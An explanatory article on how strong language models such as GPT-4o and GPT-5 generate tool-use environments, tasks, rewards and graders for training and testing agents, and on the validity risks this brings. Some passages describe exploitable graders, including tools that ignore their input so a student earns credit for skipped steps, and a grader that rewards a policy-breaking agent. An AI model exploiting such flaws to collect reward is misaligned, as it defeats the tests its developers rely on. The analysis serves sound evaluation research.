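# Using Stronger Models to Write Training Environments and Tests: Methods and Validity Risks

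## What it means for a model to write tests and training data

In synthetic data generation, one language model writes material that developers use to train or test another. (A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.) The material can be a single exam question or a simulated workplace with databases, software tools and simulated customers. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) mapped 14,767 papers that introduce or update a benchmark, a reusable test with its own scoring rules. Model-generated material appeared in 15.6% of the papers from 2022 and 49.5% of those from 2024, and the share has stayed around half since. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that 31.2% had test items that included data from language models. The two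 studies' different methods probably explain part of the gap. Bean's 29 expert readers recorded where the test items came from, while Wang had a language model label any generated material and did not measure how accurate the labels were.

Using models to write tests and training data is appealing mostly because it is cheaper and produces more material. But a high score on a generated test can reflect faults in the test or how closely the models involved are related, as well as ability.

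### The parts of a flight-booking task

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated airline in which a language model works as the booking agent. The database holds 500 customers, 300 flights between 20 American cities and 2,000 reservations. The agent cannot open this database. It can only call functions that read from it or write to it, and two of them are enough for a small example. Simplified, they look like this:

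```
search_direct_flight(origin: text, destination: text, date: text)
    Returns the direct flights on that date, with prices.

book_reservation(customer: text, flight: text, paid_bags: number, payment: text)
    Creates a booking and charges the payment method.
```

Each entry is a tool specification with a name, a list of typed parameters and a one-line description. The environment consists of the database, the tools and the rules for using them. Some of the airline's rules are enforced by the code, which returns an error if the agent tries a payment method the customer does not have. Other rules appear only in a written policy. For example, the number of free bags depends on membership tier and cabin class, and the agent has to work out the right value for paid bags from the policy text.

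Suppose a customer wants the cheapest direct flight from New York to Seattle on 20 May, with two bags, paid for with her card on file. A task combines an instruction like this with a way of checking success, and the grader is the part that does the checking. The τ-bench grader compares the final database with the one a correct agent would have produced, and also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. The reward is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1, so an agent that books the right flight but charges for one bag too many scores zero. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, which here consists of the customer's messages, the search and its results, the booking call, and the closing message.

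Yao and colleagues point out that even this strict grader can give full marks to an agent that breaks the policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a general notation in which the environment has a hidden state, here the database. At each step the agent takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. Its history is h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, …, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, o_t). The model is treated as a function π(a_t | h_t) that gives the probability of each possible next action, and training changes this function.

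### How an environment trains a model

Supervised fine-tuning works by imitation. A stronger model, the teacher, attempts the flight task several times, and the developer keeps the trajectories that the grader accepts. The developer then adjusts the student model's weights θ to make the teacher's actions more probable, by minimising L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y | x)]. Here x is the text so far, such as the customer's request and the list of flights, and y is the text to imitate, such as the correct booking call. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard objective. One good trajectory is enough to learn from. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, say this makes the method practical where good trajectories are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build.

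Reinforcement learning needs no example to copy. The student attempts the task itself, the grader scores each attempt, and training reinforces the attempts that scored well. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm that Li and colleagues describe, the student makes a group of attempts at the same task. Attempt i, with reward r_i, receives the advantage A_i = (r_i − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). If two of eight attempts at the flight booking succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58, and the update makes the successful actions more likely. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing. Because the grader's scores determine these updates, a grader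 that rejects correct bookings trains the student to avoid them.

### One model, several roles

A language model can have any of five roles in creating and using tests and training data. The generator writes the tools, data, tasks or grader. The simulated user plays the customer. The teacher produces the trajectories that the student copies. The judge scores another model's output when a database comparison is not enough. The target model is the one being evaluated.

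In τ-bench, people designed the databases, tools and policies and wrote the tasks, but the models they used to help build it all came from the GPT-4 family. GPT-4 wrote the code that filled the databases, and it also simulated the customers. GPT-4 Turbo ran trial conversations, which the researchers used to refine the task instructions. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were also among the twelve models tested. GPT-4o came first, scoring 61.2% in the retail domain and 35.2% in the airline domain. The best model from another company, Claude 3 Opus, scored 44.2% and 34.7%.

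Yao and colleagues concede "some element of implicit bias" from tuning the instructions with GPT-4 Turbo, but did not measure it. In retail, they ran every task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and rechecked the ones it mostly failed. The lead was wide there and almost nil in the airline tasks. Bias could explain this difference, but an ordinary difference in skill between the two kinds of work could explain it equally well, and the published scores are not enough to tell which is right.

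Newer projects divide the roles in much the same way. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6.1-Sol to build 16 benchmarks of 200 items each, to serve as one of two judges of their quality, and to help human reviewers verify the answers. In *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), GPT-5.5-Pro helps write and verify test items, though four judge models and ten human annotators also assess the result. Roles can also rotate over time. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which a generator expands a small seed set, filters remove some of the output, a student trains on what remains, and the student may then become the next generator.

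Wang found that 22.2% of benchmark papers combined generated material with scoring by a language model. Most of these also contained human or real-world material, and the labels do not show whether the same model generated the material and scored the answers. Still, when the models that write, score and take a test are closely related, the test offers less independent evidence than its number of items suggests.

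### Why developers generate instead of hiring

Preference data, in which an annotator picks the better of two responses, costs far less when a model produces it. Banerjee and colleagues put the price at about $1.30 per human-labelled example and one to two cents per synthetic one. The human figure is an estimate from one older project's wage bill, but no plausible correction would close the gap. For whole tasks built by people, Barber and Denain's interviewees estimated a cost of $200 to $2,000 each. For comparison, each of the four generation methods in *Envs-FORGE* (2026) used between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to produce 100 verified environments for training agents, keeping about half of the task directories it generated.

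Cheap synthetic data also stops helping sooner. In Banerjee's experiments, most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, then levelled off or fell. For general helpfulness, human data caught up only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of three base models. For summarization, it never caught up. All the synthetic examples came from one small generator, so a stronger or more varied source might well produce larger gains.

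Hiring is also slow. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main bottleneck in scaling up was managing contractors and quality control, and one wondered how to ensure that contractors were not using language models themselves.

Another reason to use a model is coverage. Letting agents practise on a real airline costs money, carries risk and exposes private data, and a simulation built by hand covers few situations. A model can generate many more by varying the membership tier, the cabin, the number of bags and the customer's temper. But it can also get facts wrong, which is one reason *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) builds fictional worlds from fixed rules, without a language model and with answers that a program can verify exactly.

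Test makers have another reason to use models to write tests. As models improve, their scores on an existing benchmark cluster near the top, and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Xiong and colleagues generated new items from existing datasets and found that models had lower scores and wider gaps between them than on the source benchmarks.

### GPT-4o as a generator

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) reports that it matched GPT-4 Turbo, the company's previous flagship, on English text and code. *Announcing GPT-4o in the API!* lists prices of $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-4 Turbo, with twice the speed and five times the rate limit. At that output price, the 2.88 million tokens used for a hundred *Envs-FORGE* environments would cost about $43. These terms made GPT-4o very attractive for generating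 thousands of tasks, and the τ-bench results suggested that it was also the best available model at calling tools.

GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Developers kept their access, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn (2026), but that is now ending too. The earliest version became unavailable on 23 October, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). OpenAI's published schedule lists the two remaining versions, from August and November 2024, as "deprecated", which means that developers can use them until the shutdown on 14 January 2027. The recommended replacement is GPT-6 Luna, which costs less per token and reasons by default before it answers.

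Researchers have meanwhile turned to stronger models to write this material. The projects above use GPT-5.5-Pro and GPT-6.1-Sol, and *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5 to draft the tasks for a τ-bench-style test. A stronger model does not always write better training material, though. *Ask to Distill* (2026) compared ways of producing programming practice questions for a student model. The student did worse with questions that its teacher model simply wrote than with questions from a weaker model tuned by reinforcement learning for that particular student and teacher.

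The shutdown also limits how far anyone can check the studies of 2024 and 2025. A reader who doubts a reported error rate will still be able to inspect the published items, but after January nobody will be able to generate a new sample through OpenAI's standard service. Banerjee and colleagues used only models with downloadable weights, partly to avoid depending on a model that its owner could change.

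### Three questions about a generated test

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. Bean and colleagues use the psychologists' term "construct validity" when the conclusion is about something abstract, such as reasoning, that no test can observe directly. With generated material, it helps to ask separately whether each item is sound, whether the whole set measures what its makers claim, and whether the test is independent of the training data.

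An item is sound if a competent agent can complete the task and the grader accepts all correct solutions and no others. Generated items often fail this standard when they aren't checked. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of the tasks in raw generated web environments had a workable sequence of steps within a set limit. Student models trained in those environments did poorly because the environment caused many of their failures. Human authors make mistakes too. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed GPT-4o attempts and found that 4 came from a typo or an ambiguity in the task. When items are checked, a high proportion can be sound. Reviewers passed 96% to 100% of the answers in each of Xiong's 16 benchmarks, though they had help from the model that wrote them, and the items started from data that people had already annotated.

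A test can measure the wrong thing even if every item in it is flawless. τ-bench is meant to test, among other abilities, whether an agent follows company rules. Removing the policy document lowered GPT-4o's score by only 4.4 percentage points on the retail tasks, compared with 22.4 on the airline tasks. A good retail score is therefore weak evidence of rule-following, since an agent can get most of it by using common sense, while a good airline score is stronger evidence. A model that writes test items can cause the same problem by producing many variations on the few situations it generates most readily.

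Independence is the hardest of the three to see. Suppose a developer has GPT-4o write 10,000 airline tasks, trains a student on 9,000 and tests it on the rest. No task appears twice, but the training and test tasks share tools, phrasing and stock scenarios, and the student may have learned those instead of how to book flights. Test content can also leak into the training data through the generator, which may have memorised public benchmarks and may reword them when it writes that data. *PhantomEnvironments* raises this risk about language models as authors. Reading the test items one by one will expose neither problem, because each item may be good on its own. Somebody has to compare them with the training data, or at least know which model wrote both.

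## How GPT-4o turns a question into a tool-use environment

People designed τ-bench's databases, tools and rules by hand. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments*, gave most of that work to GPT-4o. The group, from Fudan University and ByteDance, wanted a large supply of environments for reinforcement learning. Online tools suit this poorly because they have outages and limit how often a program may call them, and scoring with a judge model introduces that model's bias. So people write a question and its answer, GPT-4o writes small Python functions that can answer it, and everything runs on the developer's own machines. The paper first appeared in August 2025 and was published in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. Ye and colleagues also released the code and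 data.

### Five stages for one question

The best worked example comes from *ToolHop* (Ye, Du and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark also built with GPT-4o. Nine of the eleven people who worked on the training pipeline also worked on ToolHop, and the two projects' prompts for designing, enlarging and coding the tools are nearly identical. One ToolHop question asks for the weekday of birth of the English inventor who developed the Richard Hornsby & Sons oil engine.

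The first stage, scenario decomposition, splits the question into three sub-questions: who developed the engine (Herbert Akroyd Stuart), when he was born (28 January 1864), and what day of the week that was (Thursday). The question is "multi-hop" because each sub-question after the first needs the previous answer. The pipeline also covers single questions, sets of independent questions, and mixtures of independent and dependent ones. None of the five GPT-4o prompts in Ye and colleagues' appendix is for this stage, so people probably split the questions when they write them.

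In document generation, GPT-4o writes a tool specification for each sub-question, but no code yet. The prompt instructs it to identify the information the question calls for and then design a tool that could also handle similar questions. Two solved examples show the style. In one, the tool for a question about walking distance to a school has eight parameters, including traffic conditions and two ways of avoiding toll roads. For the first sub-question about the oil engine, GPT-4o specified a tool called `inventor_lookup`, which requires a company name and an invention name and optionally takes an inventor's name and a switch for historical context.

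In the function integration stage, GPT-4o receives all the tool specifications for a question and merges tools that do the same job. The oil-engine question needs an inventor search, a birth-date search and a weekday calculator, so there is probably nothing to merge. If the question instead compared the birthdays of two inventors, there would be two birth-date tools, and GPT-4o would merge them into one.

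Complexity scaling then makes the tools harder to use. GPT-4o widens each tool's purpose, adds parameters, and replaces some plain text fields with lists or nested structures, while preserving the original use. `inventor_lookup` gained a patent number, a date range and a choice of output format, and now has seven parameters. Across ToolHop, the same kind of refinement raised the average from 3.49 to 5.91 parameters per tool, and nearly all of the added parameters are optional. The newer pipeline also adds tools that the question does not need. A single-hop question in the training set comes with eight tools on average, but the student needs only one of them.

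The last stage, localized deployment, turns each specification into a Python function. GPT-4o sees the specification together with the sub-question and its correct answer, and the prompt requires the function to return text that contains this answer. It also asks for error messages for bad inputs and for "additional return values" where the specification calls for them. Simplified, the part of `inventor_lookup` that Ye and colleagues print in the ToolHop paper looks like this:

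```
inventor_lookup(company, invention, ...):
    record = { inventor:  "Herbert Akroyd Stuart",
               company:   whatever company the caller gave,
               invention: whatever invention the caller gave }
```

The fifth prompt checks the code. GPT-4o reads the sub-question and the finished function, then either writes a call that should solve the sub-question or reports that no such call exists. Running the call shows whether it returns the expected answer.

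### A reward for solving sub-questions

Ye and colleagues reward each step of an attempt separately. In their formula, p is the number of tool calls in the student's output at that step, q is the number of sub-questions those calls solve, and t is the number of sub-questions still unsolved.

```
R =  2q/(p + 1)   if the output contains at least one call
     −0.5         otherwise, if the output is empty
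     −0.3         otherwise, if it has a format error
     1/(t + 1)    otherwise, if it contains the correct final answer
     0.5          otherwise, if no sub-question remains unsolved
     0            in every other case
```

The first line matters most. If three calls solve three sub-questions, the reward is 2 × 3/(3 + 1) = 1.5. If the student needs five calls to solve the same three, it is 2 × 3/(5 + 1) = 1.0. The expression is the harmonic mean of two simpler rewards, the precision q/p and the plain count q:

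2 × (q/p) × q / (q/p + q) = 2q/(p + 1)

For the oil-engine question, a student that looks up the inventor first earns 2 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1 for that step, and can earn 1 again for each of the next two steps. A student that makes all three calls at once has to guess the name and the birth date. If only the first call works, it earns 2 × 1/(3 + 1) = 0.5. When Ye and colleagues required untrained models to use the ToolHop tools, Qwen2.5-32B (an open model from Alibaba) made simultaneous calls on 75% of the questions, often with invented parameter values.

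The other lines apply to outputs without a call. A student that has solved every sub-question and gives the right answer earns 1. If it gives the right answer from memory with all three sub-questions unsolved, it earns 1/4, less than it earns for one useful call. The reward therefore favors tool use even when the student could answer correctly without it.

Ye and colleagues compared four versions of the first line by training Qwen2.5-7B with each. The table shows the reward each version gives in three situations and the result of training.

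| Reward | 3 solved in 3 calls | 3 solved in 5 calls | 1 solved in 3 calls | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q/p | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.33 | Incomplete tasks |
| q | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Too many calls |
| q²/p | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.33 | Unstable training |
| 2q/(p + 1) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Best overall |

The q/p reward fails because one correct call gets the same reward as three correct calls, so the student isn't rewarded for attempting more. The q reward fails because it doesn't penalize extra calls. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure of q²/p to its discrete values, but all four rewards take discrete values. Its range may be a better explanation, since the reward for a perfect step grows without limit under q²/p and stays below 2 under their formula. The comparison covers only one small model, so the ranking may not hold for others.

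### Scores before and after training

The training set has 2,215 questions and the test set has 200, 50 for each of the four scenarios. Ye and colleagues trained four Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and trained the two Qwen3 models both with and without written reasoning before each output. They trained each setup with two related algorithms, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and Reinforce++, producing twelve trained models. Training ran for three passes over the data, and the current model generated new attempts before each pass.

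The paper's own test uses Solve-F1, which combines the share of calls that solved something with the share of sub-questions solved. The other tests are ToolHop, τ-bench and RoTBench. RoTBench tests whether models can still use tools whose names and parameters are noisy. The last column is the average change across the twelve trained models, calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B before | After GRPO | Average change, all 12 |
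|---|---|---|---|
| Own test, Solve-F1 | 25.97 | 46.78 | +16.1 |
| ToolHop, correct answers | 11.99 | 29.68 | +7.9 |
| τ-bench, tasks completed | 5.91 | 6.91 | +9.6 |
| RoTBench, fully correct calls | 15.43 | 18.95 | +3.6 |

τ-bench is the most convincing of these tests because other people built it, around tasks that look quite unlike the training questions. All twelve models improved on it. For Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, though, the rise from 5.91 to 6.91 comes from a single task. The model solved three of the 50 airline tasks instead of two, and its retail score did not move. The best result was much stronger: Qwen3-8B with reasoning, trained with Reinforce++, went from 6 to 16 airline tasks and from 24 to 38 of the 115 retail tasks. These scores are best compared only with each other. GPT-4o completed 40.9% of the retail tasks here, with GPT-4o also playing the customer, against the 61.2%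 that Yao and colleagues reported.

ToolHop is less independent, since it shares a generator and most of its prompts with the training data. Its score is also an average of three conditions. For Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, accuracy rose from 11.36% to 44.32% when the model had to use tools and from 15.68% to 37.79% when tools were optional. When it had to answer without tools, accuracy fell from 8.94% to 6.93%. Five of the twelve models got worse in that condition, which fits a reward that gives little credit for answers from memory.

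Other scores fell too. With reasoning and GRPO, Qwen3-8B dropped from 43.02% to 38.69% on ToolHop when tools were optional, and its overall ToolHop score slipped from 40.70% to 40.50%. On the noise-free part of RoTBench, Qwen2.5-14B with GRPO chose the right tool 76.19% of the time, down from 83.81%. Ye and colleagues also tested the models before and after training on six public tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, and report that the models kept their general abilities.

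Part of the ToolHop gain may come from fixing a formatting problem. In the ToolHop paper, Ye and colleagues also tested untrained models with ReAct, a prompting format in which the model writes out its reasoning before each call. With optional tools, ReAct raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 16.18% to 40.50%, slightly above the 37.79% that the GRPO-trained model reached in the ordinary format. So the untrained model could already solve many of the questions it failed in the ordinary format. Training that fixes this problem is useful, but it's a smaller achievement than teaching a model to plan a chain of calls. Ye and colleagues did not test whether their trained models still have an advantage under ReAct.

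### Functions that know one answer

GPT-4o writes each function for a particular question and answer, and the automatic check tests the function only on that question. The procedure does not ensure that the function works for any other valid input.

How well GPT-4o does depends on the kind of tool. It can write a working weekday calculator, because a few lines of Python give the right day for any date. A lookup tool needs facts, and GPT-4o supplies very few. The printed lines of `inventor_lookup` give Herbert Akroyd Stuart as the inventor for any company and invention, though later lines may check the inputs. Another ToolHop function is described as searching a comprehensive database of album release dates, but the database contains only *Boy* by U2, and any other title returns an error. Even for that album, the added parameters don't work properly. A request for the deluxe edition returns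 a date in 2008, but if the caller also gives the United States as the region, the function returns the original 1980 date, because the regional date overwrites the one for the edition.

If a tool ignores its input, the student can get credit for wrong calls. Suppose the birth-date tool returned 28 January 1864 for every name. The student could then skip the first step, pass any name, and still get credit for solving a sub-question. The environment would accept the calls in any order, even though the question was written to require multiple hops.

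Tools that are too strict cause the opposite problem. One example from Ye and colleagues asks who succeeded Emir Nawaf Al-Ahmad Al-Jaber Al-Sabah of Kuwait after his death in December 2023. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B passed the emir's name without his title, put "Emir" in the separate field for his role, and gave the correct date and country, but the tool found no successor. The GRPO-trained model put "Emir" both in the role field and in front of the name, left out an optional field for the level of government, and got the right answer. Ye and colleagues attribute the first failure to the model reading the question carelessly. But a real database of political leaders should accept either call, and the trained model's advantage was at least partly that it copied the question's wording.

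The same thing happened when Qwen3-8B was asked about clashes between Palestinians and Israeli police on 5 April 2023. In reasoning mode, it called an event-search tool with the correct date, a sensible event type and a plausible region, but the tool found no events. Without reasoning, it gave the same region and date but used keywords from the question, and the tool returned the Al-Aqsa Mosque. One ToolHop trajectory includes both kinds of tool. A biography tool had no data on the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, but an arithmetic tool correctly reversed the digits of his birth year, 1912, which the model had supplied without a tool result.

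These limits may be acceptable in training. Small local functions are free to run and give the same result every time, and real services also reject reasonable requests, so a student has to learn to try again. But a rejection from one of these functions does not show whether the request was sensible. A correct call that the function rejects earns zero, the same as a foolish one, so training favours whichever wording the function happens to accept.

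Ye and colleagues attribute the gains to a better understanding of context. For each trained model, they identified the three parts of the network that changed most. Across all the models, 30 of these 36 parts were feed-forward blocks in the first three layers, where the network starts to process its input. Their explanation is plausible, but a model that had only learned to copy names and phrases exactly might well show the same pattern.

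In the paper and its appendices, Ye and colleagues report human work only on the questions and mention no human review of the tool specifications, the functions or the finished test set. They also do not give the share of functions that failed the automatic check. The training and test sets together contain roughly 9,700 sub-questions. A simple audit would be to call a sample of the lookup functions with a second valid input, or with the original input reworded, and count the correct results.

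Starting from code that already works also avoids the problem. Du, Gong and colleagues, who include several of the same ByteDance researchers, build their CodeGym environments from programming problems. The tools are pieces of working solutions to those problems, so they compute a result from the input rather than depending on one stored answer.

### The test from the same pipeline

The largest average gain was on the test that Ye and colleagues made with their own pipeline. They state that its 200 questions do not overlap with the training questions, but they do not explain how they checked. Because the two sets share a generator and prompts, a student that has learned to copy names exactly from the question will do better on this test even if it is no better at choosing tools.

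GPT-4o solved only 13 of the 50 single-hop questions, which need just one successful call each, even though it had helped write the tools. It did better in the most complicated scenario, where it solved 58% of the sub-questions. Answering from memory without calling a tool can explain at most nine of the 37 single-hop failures, because a question with no calls automatically gets a precision of 1, and GPT-4o's average precision on these questions was 18.83%. On at least 28 questions, then, GPT-4o called a tool and never got the answer. It may have chosen the wrong tool or filled in the parameters badly, but the Kuwait example suggests that some of these calls were reasonable and the functions rejected them. The longer questions may be easier because more of their steps are calculations, which the functions can perform.

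The test also affects the paper's claim that trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters beat the strongest commercial models on average. That average covers eight scores, three of which come from the paper's own test. On all eight, Qwen3-8B with GRPO averages 45.43 and GPT-4o 42.79. On the five from outside benchmarks, GPT-4o averages 46.7 and Qwen3-8B 42.3, the best result of any trained model. The τ-bench results show that the small models did improve, but their lead over GPT-4o depends on a test built the same way as their training data.

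## Building tasks backwards from executable tools and databases

Ye and colleagues started from a question and had GPT-4o write functions around its known answer. *ASTRA* (2026) also starts from the question, and has a model rewrite a tool's code until the output contains the answer. In reverse generation, a program or a model first produces a valid sequence of tool calls or a filled database, and a model then writes an instruction that leads to that result. In the common version, which Li and colleagues call "reverse synthesis," an agent explores an environment and a model writes tasks from what it found.

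In the flight-booking task, a developer who writes the request first still has to find out whether the database contains a direct flight to Seattle on 20 May, whether the tools can find it, and what the database should look like afterwards. Working backwards, the developer instead picks a route and a date, runs the search and the booking, saves the changed database, and asks a model to describe what the customer wanted. The recorded run then supplies a solution and a correct final state for the grader. The instruction is now the weak point, because the model might leave out that the customer wanted the cheapest flight, or describe a request that nobody would make.

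### How RandomWorld builds a task

*Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025) presents RandomWorld, a pipeline in which a program constructs the tasks and GPT-4o writes the text. The researchers defined 73 base types by hand, such as month name, movie title, hotel rating and price. Some types are special cases of others, so an actor's name also counts as a person's name. Each base type has a generator that produces random examples and a recognizer that tests whether a value belongs to the type. The price generator, for example, draws a number between 1 and 5,000 with two decimal places.

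To make a tool, the program samples input and output types, such as a stock ticker and a date as inputs and a price as output. GPT-4o proposes a name and description for a tool with these types, then rates from 1 to 5 how plausible and realistic the description is. The program discards tools that score below 4. About 11% of the candidates passed, probably because most random combinations of types make no sense.

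The surviving tools run without anyone writing code for them. When an agent calls one, the recognizers check the inputs, and an input of the wrong type produces an error message. Otherwise the tool returns a random value from the generator for its output type and stores it, so repeating the call returns the same value.

The program then strings tools together, using only their types:

```
available = types of the values that the user will supply
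repeat until there are L calls (L is between 2 and 8):
    pick a tool whose inputs all match available types
    record which values it takes
    add its outputs to the available types
delete every call that the final result does not depend on
if any were deleted, add new calls and trim again
```

In one example, the user asks for the total cost of two items in an Amazon cart at the lowest available price. The sequence looks up each item, finds its price and adds the two prices. It branches because neither lookup depends on the other.

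Once the sequence is complete, the program fills in the values and stores the last output as the goal. GPT-4o then writes the instruction. It sees the tool descriptions, the sequence and the values the user supplies, but the program replaces all other values with placeholders so that GPT-4o cannot reveal an intermediate result. GPT-4o then tries to reach the goal from its own instruction, and the program discards the environment if GPT-4o fails. About 60% of environments remained after generation, and the losses seem to include duplicate sequences as well as failed checks. Generation cost about $150 in API fees, or a little over a cent for each of the 12,000 training environments.

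Matching types ensure that a sequence of tool calls runs, but not that it makes sense. In one published task, the agent must find a recent tweet from a city known for Afghan food, convert the year of the tweet to a weekday, get a recipe for that weekday, and subtract the year from the recipe's rating. The correct answer is −2008.6. One tool dates the tweet to 2041, and another extracts the year 2011 from that date. A student that takes the year to be 2041 gets no reward, because the grader accepts only an exact match with the stored goal.

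The random values fix one fault of Ye and colleagues' functions. A wrong input almost always gives a wrong output, so a student cannot skip a step and still reach the answer. But random values also train the student to accept a tool's output even when it can detect that the output is wrong.

Later pipelines choose tool sequences more carefully. *EnvFactory* (2026) samples chains of logically dependent tools and spreads each chain over several conversation turns, with one to five tools per turn. In *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a model first explores the environment, and a later step generates tasks from the calls that worked and the changes they made.

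### What training on RandomWorld achieved

Sullivan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on environments built from 550 generated tools and six handwritten calculator functions. They trained one copy of each model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and another with GRPO. The RandomWorld test has 276 environments with 75 tools that the models had not seen. ToolQA questions require databases and other working tools. In NESTFUL, the model has to write a whole chain of function calls without seeing any outputs. All scores are out of 100.

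| Test | Llama before | Llama SFT | Llama GRPO | Qwen before | Qwen SFT | Qwen GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomWorld test | 48.3 | 85.5 | 72.1 | 10.9 | 71.4 | 53.6 |
| ToolQA, easy | 23.6 | 8.6 | 25.1 | 25.8 | 30.7 | 24.3 |
| ToolQA, hard | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| NESTFUL, choice of functions | 53 | 61 | 89 | 90 | 96 | 92 |
| NESTFUL, final answer | 16 | 4 | 10 | 28 | 32 | 30 |

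The gains are very large on the pipeline's own test and mixed elsewhere. Qwen with SFT improved on every measure. Llama got better at choosing functions but worse at reaching the right answer, whichever way it was trained. The untrained models' NESTFUL scores come from the NESTFUL paper, so a difference in set-up could account for some of the change.

Sullivan and colleagues also conclude that more data gives better results. Their own test clearly supports this, since Qwen with GRPO dropped from 53.6 to 34.8 when trained on a quarter of the tasks. The same cut barely changed scores on the outside tests, where easy ToolQA went from 24.3 to 25.0 and NESTFUL answers from 30 to 29.

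### What a solve check throws away

A solve check cannot distinguish a broken task from a hard one. GPT-4o may fail because the instruction lacks a necessary detail or because the task is too hard for it, and the program discards the environment in both cases. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that this may remove the most difficult tasks.

A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 tasks, of which 200 are broken, 400 are sound and easy, and 400 are sound and hard. The checker solves 95% of the easy tasks, 30% of the hard ones, and none of the broken ones. Keeping only the tasks it solves removes all 200 broken tasks but also 300 sound ones, and the share of hard tasks among the sound ones falls from 50% to 24%.

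Sullivan and colleagues reduce this loss by giving the checker extra help. It gets the exact input and output types with examples, it gets only the tools the task needs, listed in the order of the correct calls, and it does not have to log in to any app. If this help doubled the checker's success rate on the hard tasks in the example to 60%, those tasks would still make up only 39% of the tasks that remained. This help makes the right tool easier to find, but it does less for tasks that require difficult reasoning.

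This help also lets some bad tasks through. In one published task, the agent must find a Starbucks product to go with an October recipe, taking into account the peak tourism season and daylight hours of a city famous for that style of cooking. The correct solution passes the number of daylight hours to a tool that suggests drinks by calorie range, though the instruction never mentions calories. The checker can guess this step because it is given seven tools in order, but the student has to find it among fourteen.

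Losing hard tasks does less harm in training than in testing. In training with GRPO, a student learns nothing from a task it never solves, and many tasks that GPT-4o fails would also be too hard for a student with 7 billion parameters. But a benchmark filtered this way has few items that the checker cannot solve, so a stronger model has little room to score higher.

Developers can check tasks without a solver by replaying recorded tool calls. In *ToolSpace* (2026), a model writes the task from a chain of calls that has already run. The pipeline keeps the task if running the chain again passes every check on the final state, the intermediate states and the outputs. This method keeps hard tasks, but it also keeps vague ones because the replay never uses the instruction.

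SynthAPI, the pipeline in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), has the model that built the environment write a solution program. It keeps a task only if the check v fails on the starting database Db⁰ and passes after the solution π* has run, that is, if v(Db⁰) = 0 and v(Exec(π*, Db⁰)) = 1. The first condition is easy to test and catches tasks that need no work and checks that accept anything. The second shows that the task is possible, but the builder has access to the check when it writes the solution, so a pass is weak evidence that the instruction is clear.

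Other projects still use solvers but get more information from them. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) has several different agents attempt each task, and treats their successes as evidence that the task is solvable and their success rates as a measure of difficulty. In *ProgAgent* (2026), an independent agent writes its own solution, looks for inconsistencies between the instruction and the grader, and has faulty tasks repaired. The pipeline then measures difficulty and keeps only tasks that models solve sometimes but less than 80% of the time. This filter removed 35 of 250 tasks. It drops tasks that no model solves, even though, after the repairs, such tasks are more likely to be hard than broken.

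### Agent World Model

Newer models can write the whole application behind a set of tools, so the tools no longer need to return random values. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-5 to build 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks. Their pipeline, Agent World Model, writes the tasks first, but treats them as requirements for the software. One database and one set of tools must support all ten tasks in an environment, and no tool is written around a single answer.

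GPT-5 expands 100 popular websites into 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop or a clinic's appointment system. One filter keeps scenarios in which users change stored records, and another removes near-duplicates. For each remaining scenario, GPT-5 writes ten tasks that an agent can complete using only tools, without clicking on pages.

It then works out which database tables the tasks need. Canceling an order, for example, requires an orders table with a status column. It next adds sample records that make every task possible from the start, so a task about updating stock needs a product that is in stock. The average environment has 18.5 tables and 129 records.

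Once the database exists, GPT-5 specifies every tool before writing the Python code, because writing the code directly often produced inconsistent tools in pilot runs. The resulting code averages 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines. Agents use the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software.

For each task, GPT-5 also writes a verification function that compares the database before and after an attempt and reports the relevant changes. GPT-5 then acts as a judge, reading this report and the trajectory to decide whether the agent completed the task (reward 1), completed part of it (0.1), or failed because of its own mistake or a fault in the environment (0). Wang and colleagues added the judge because code alone sometimes rejected good work. *VerifierBench* (2026) found the same weakness in other generated graders, which reject invalid solutions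 more reliably than they accept valid ones.

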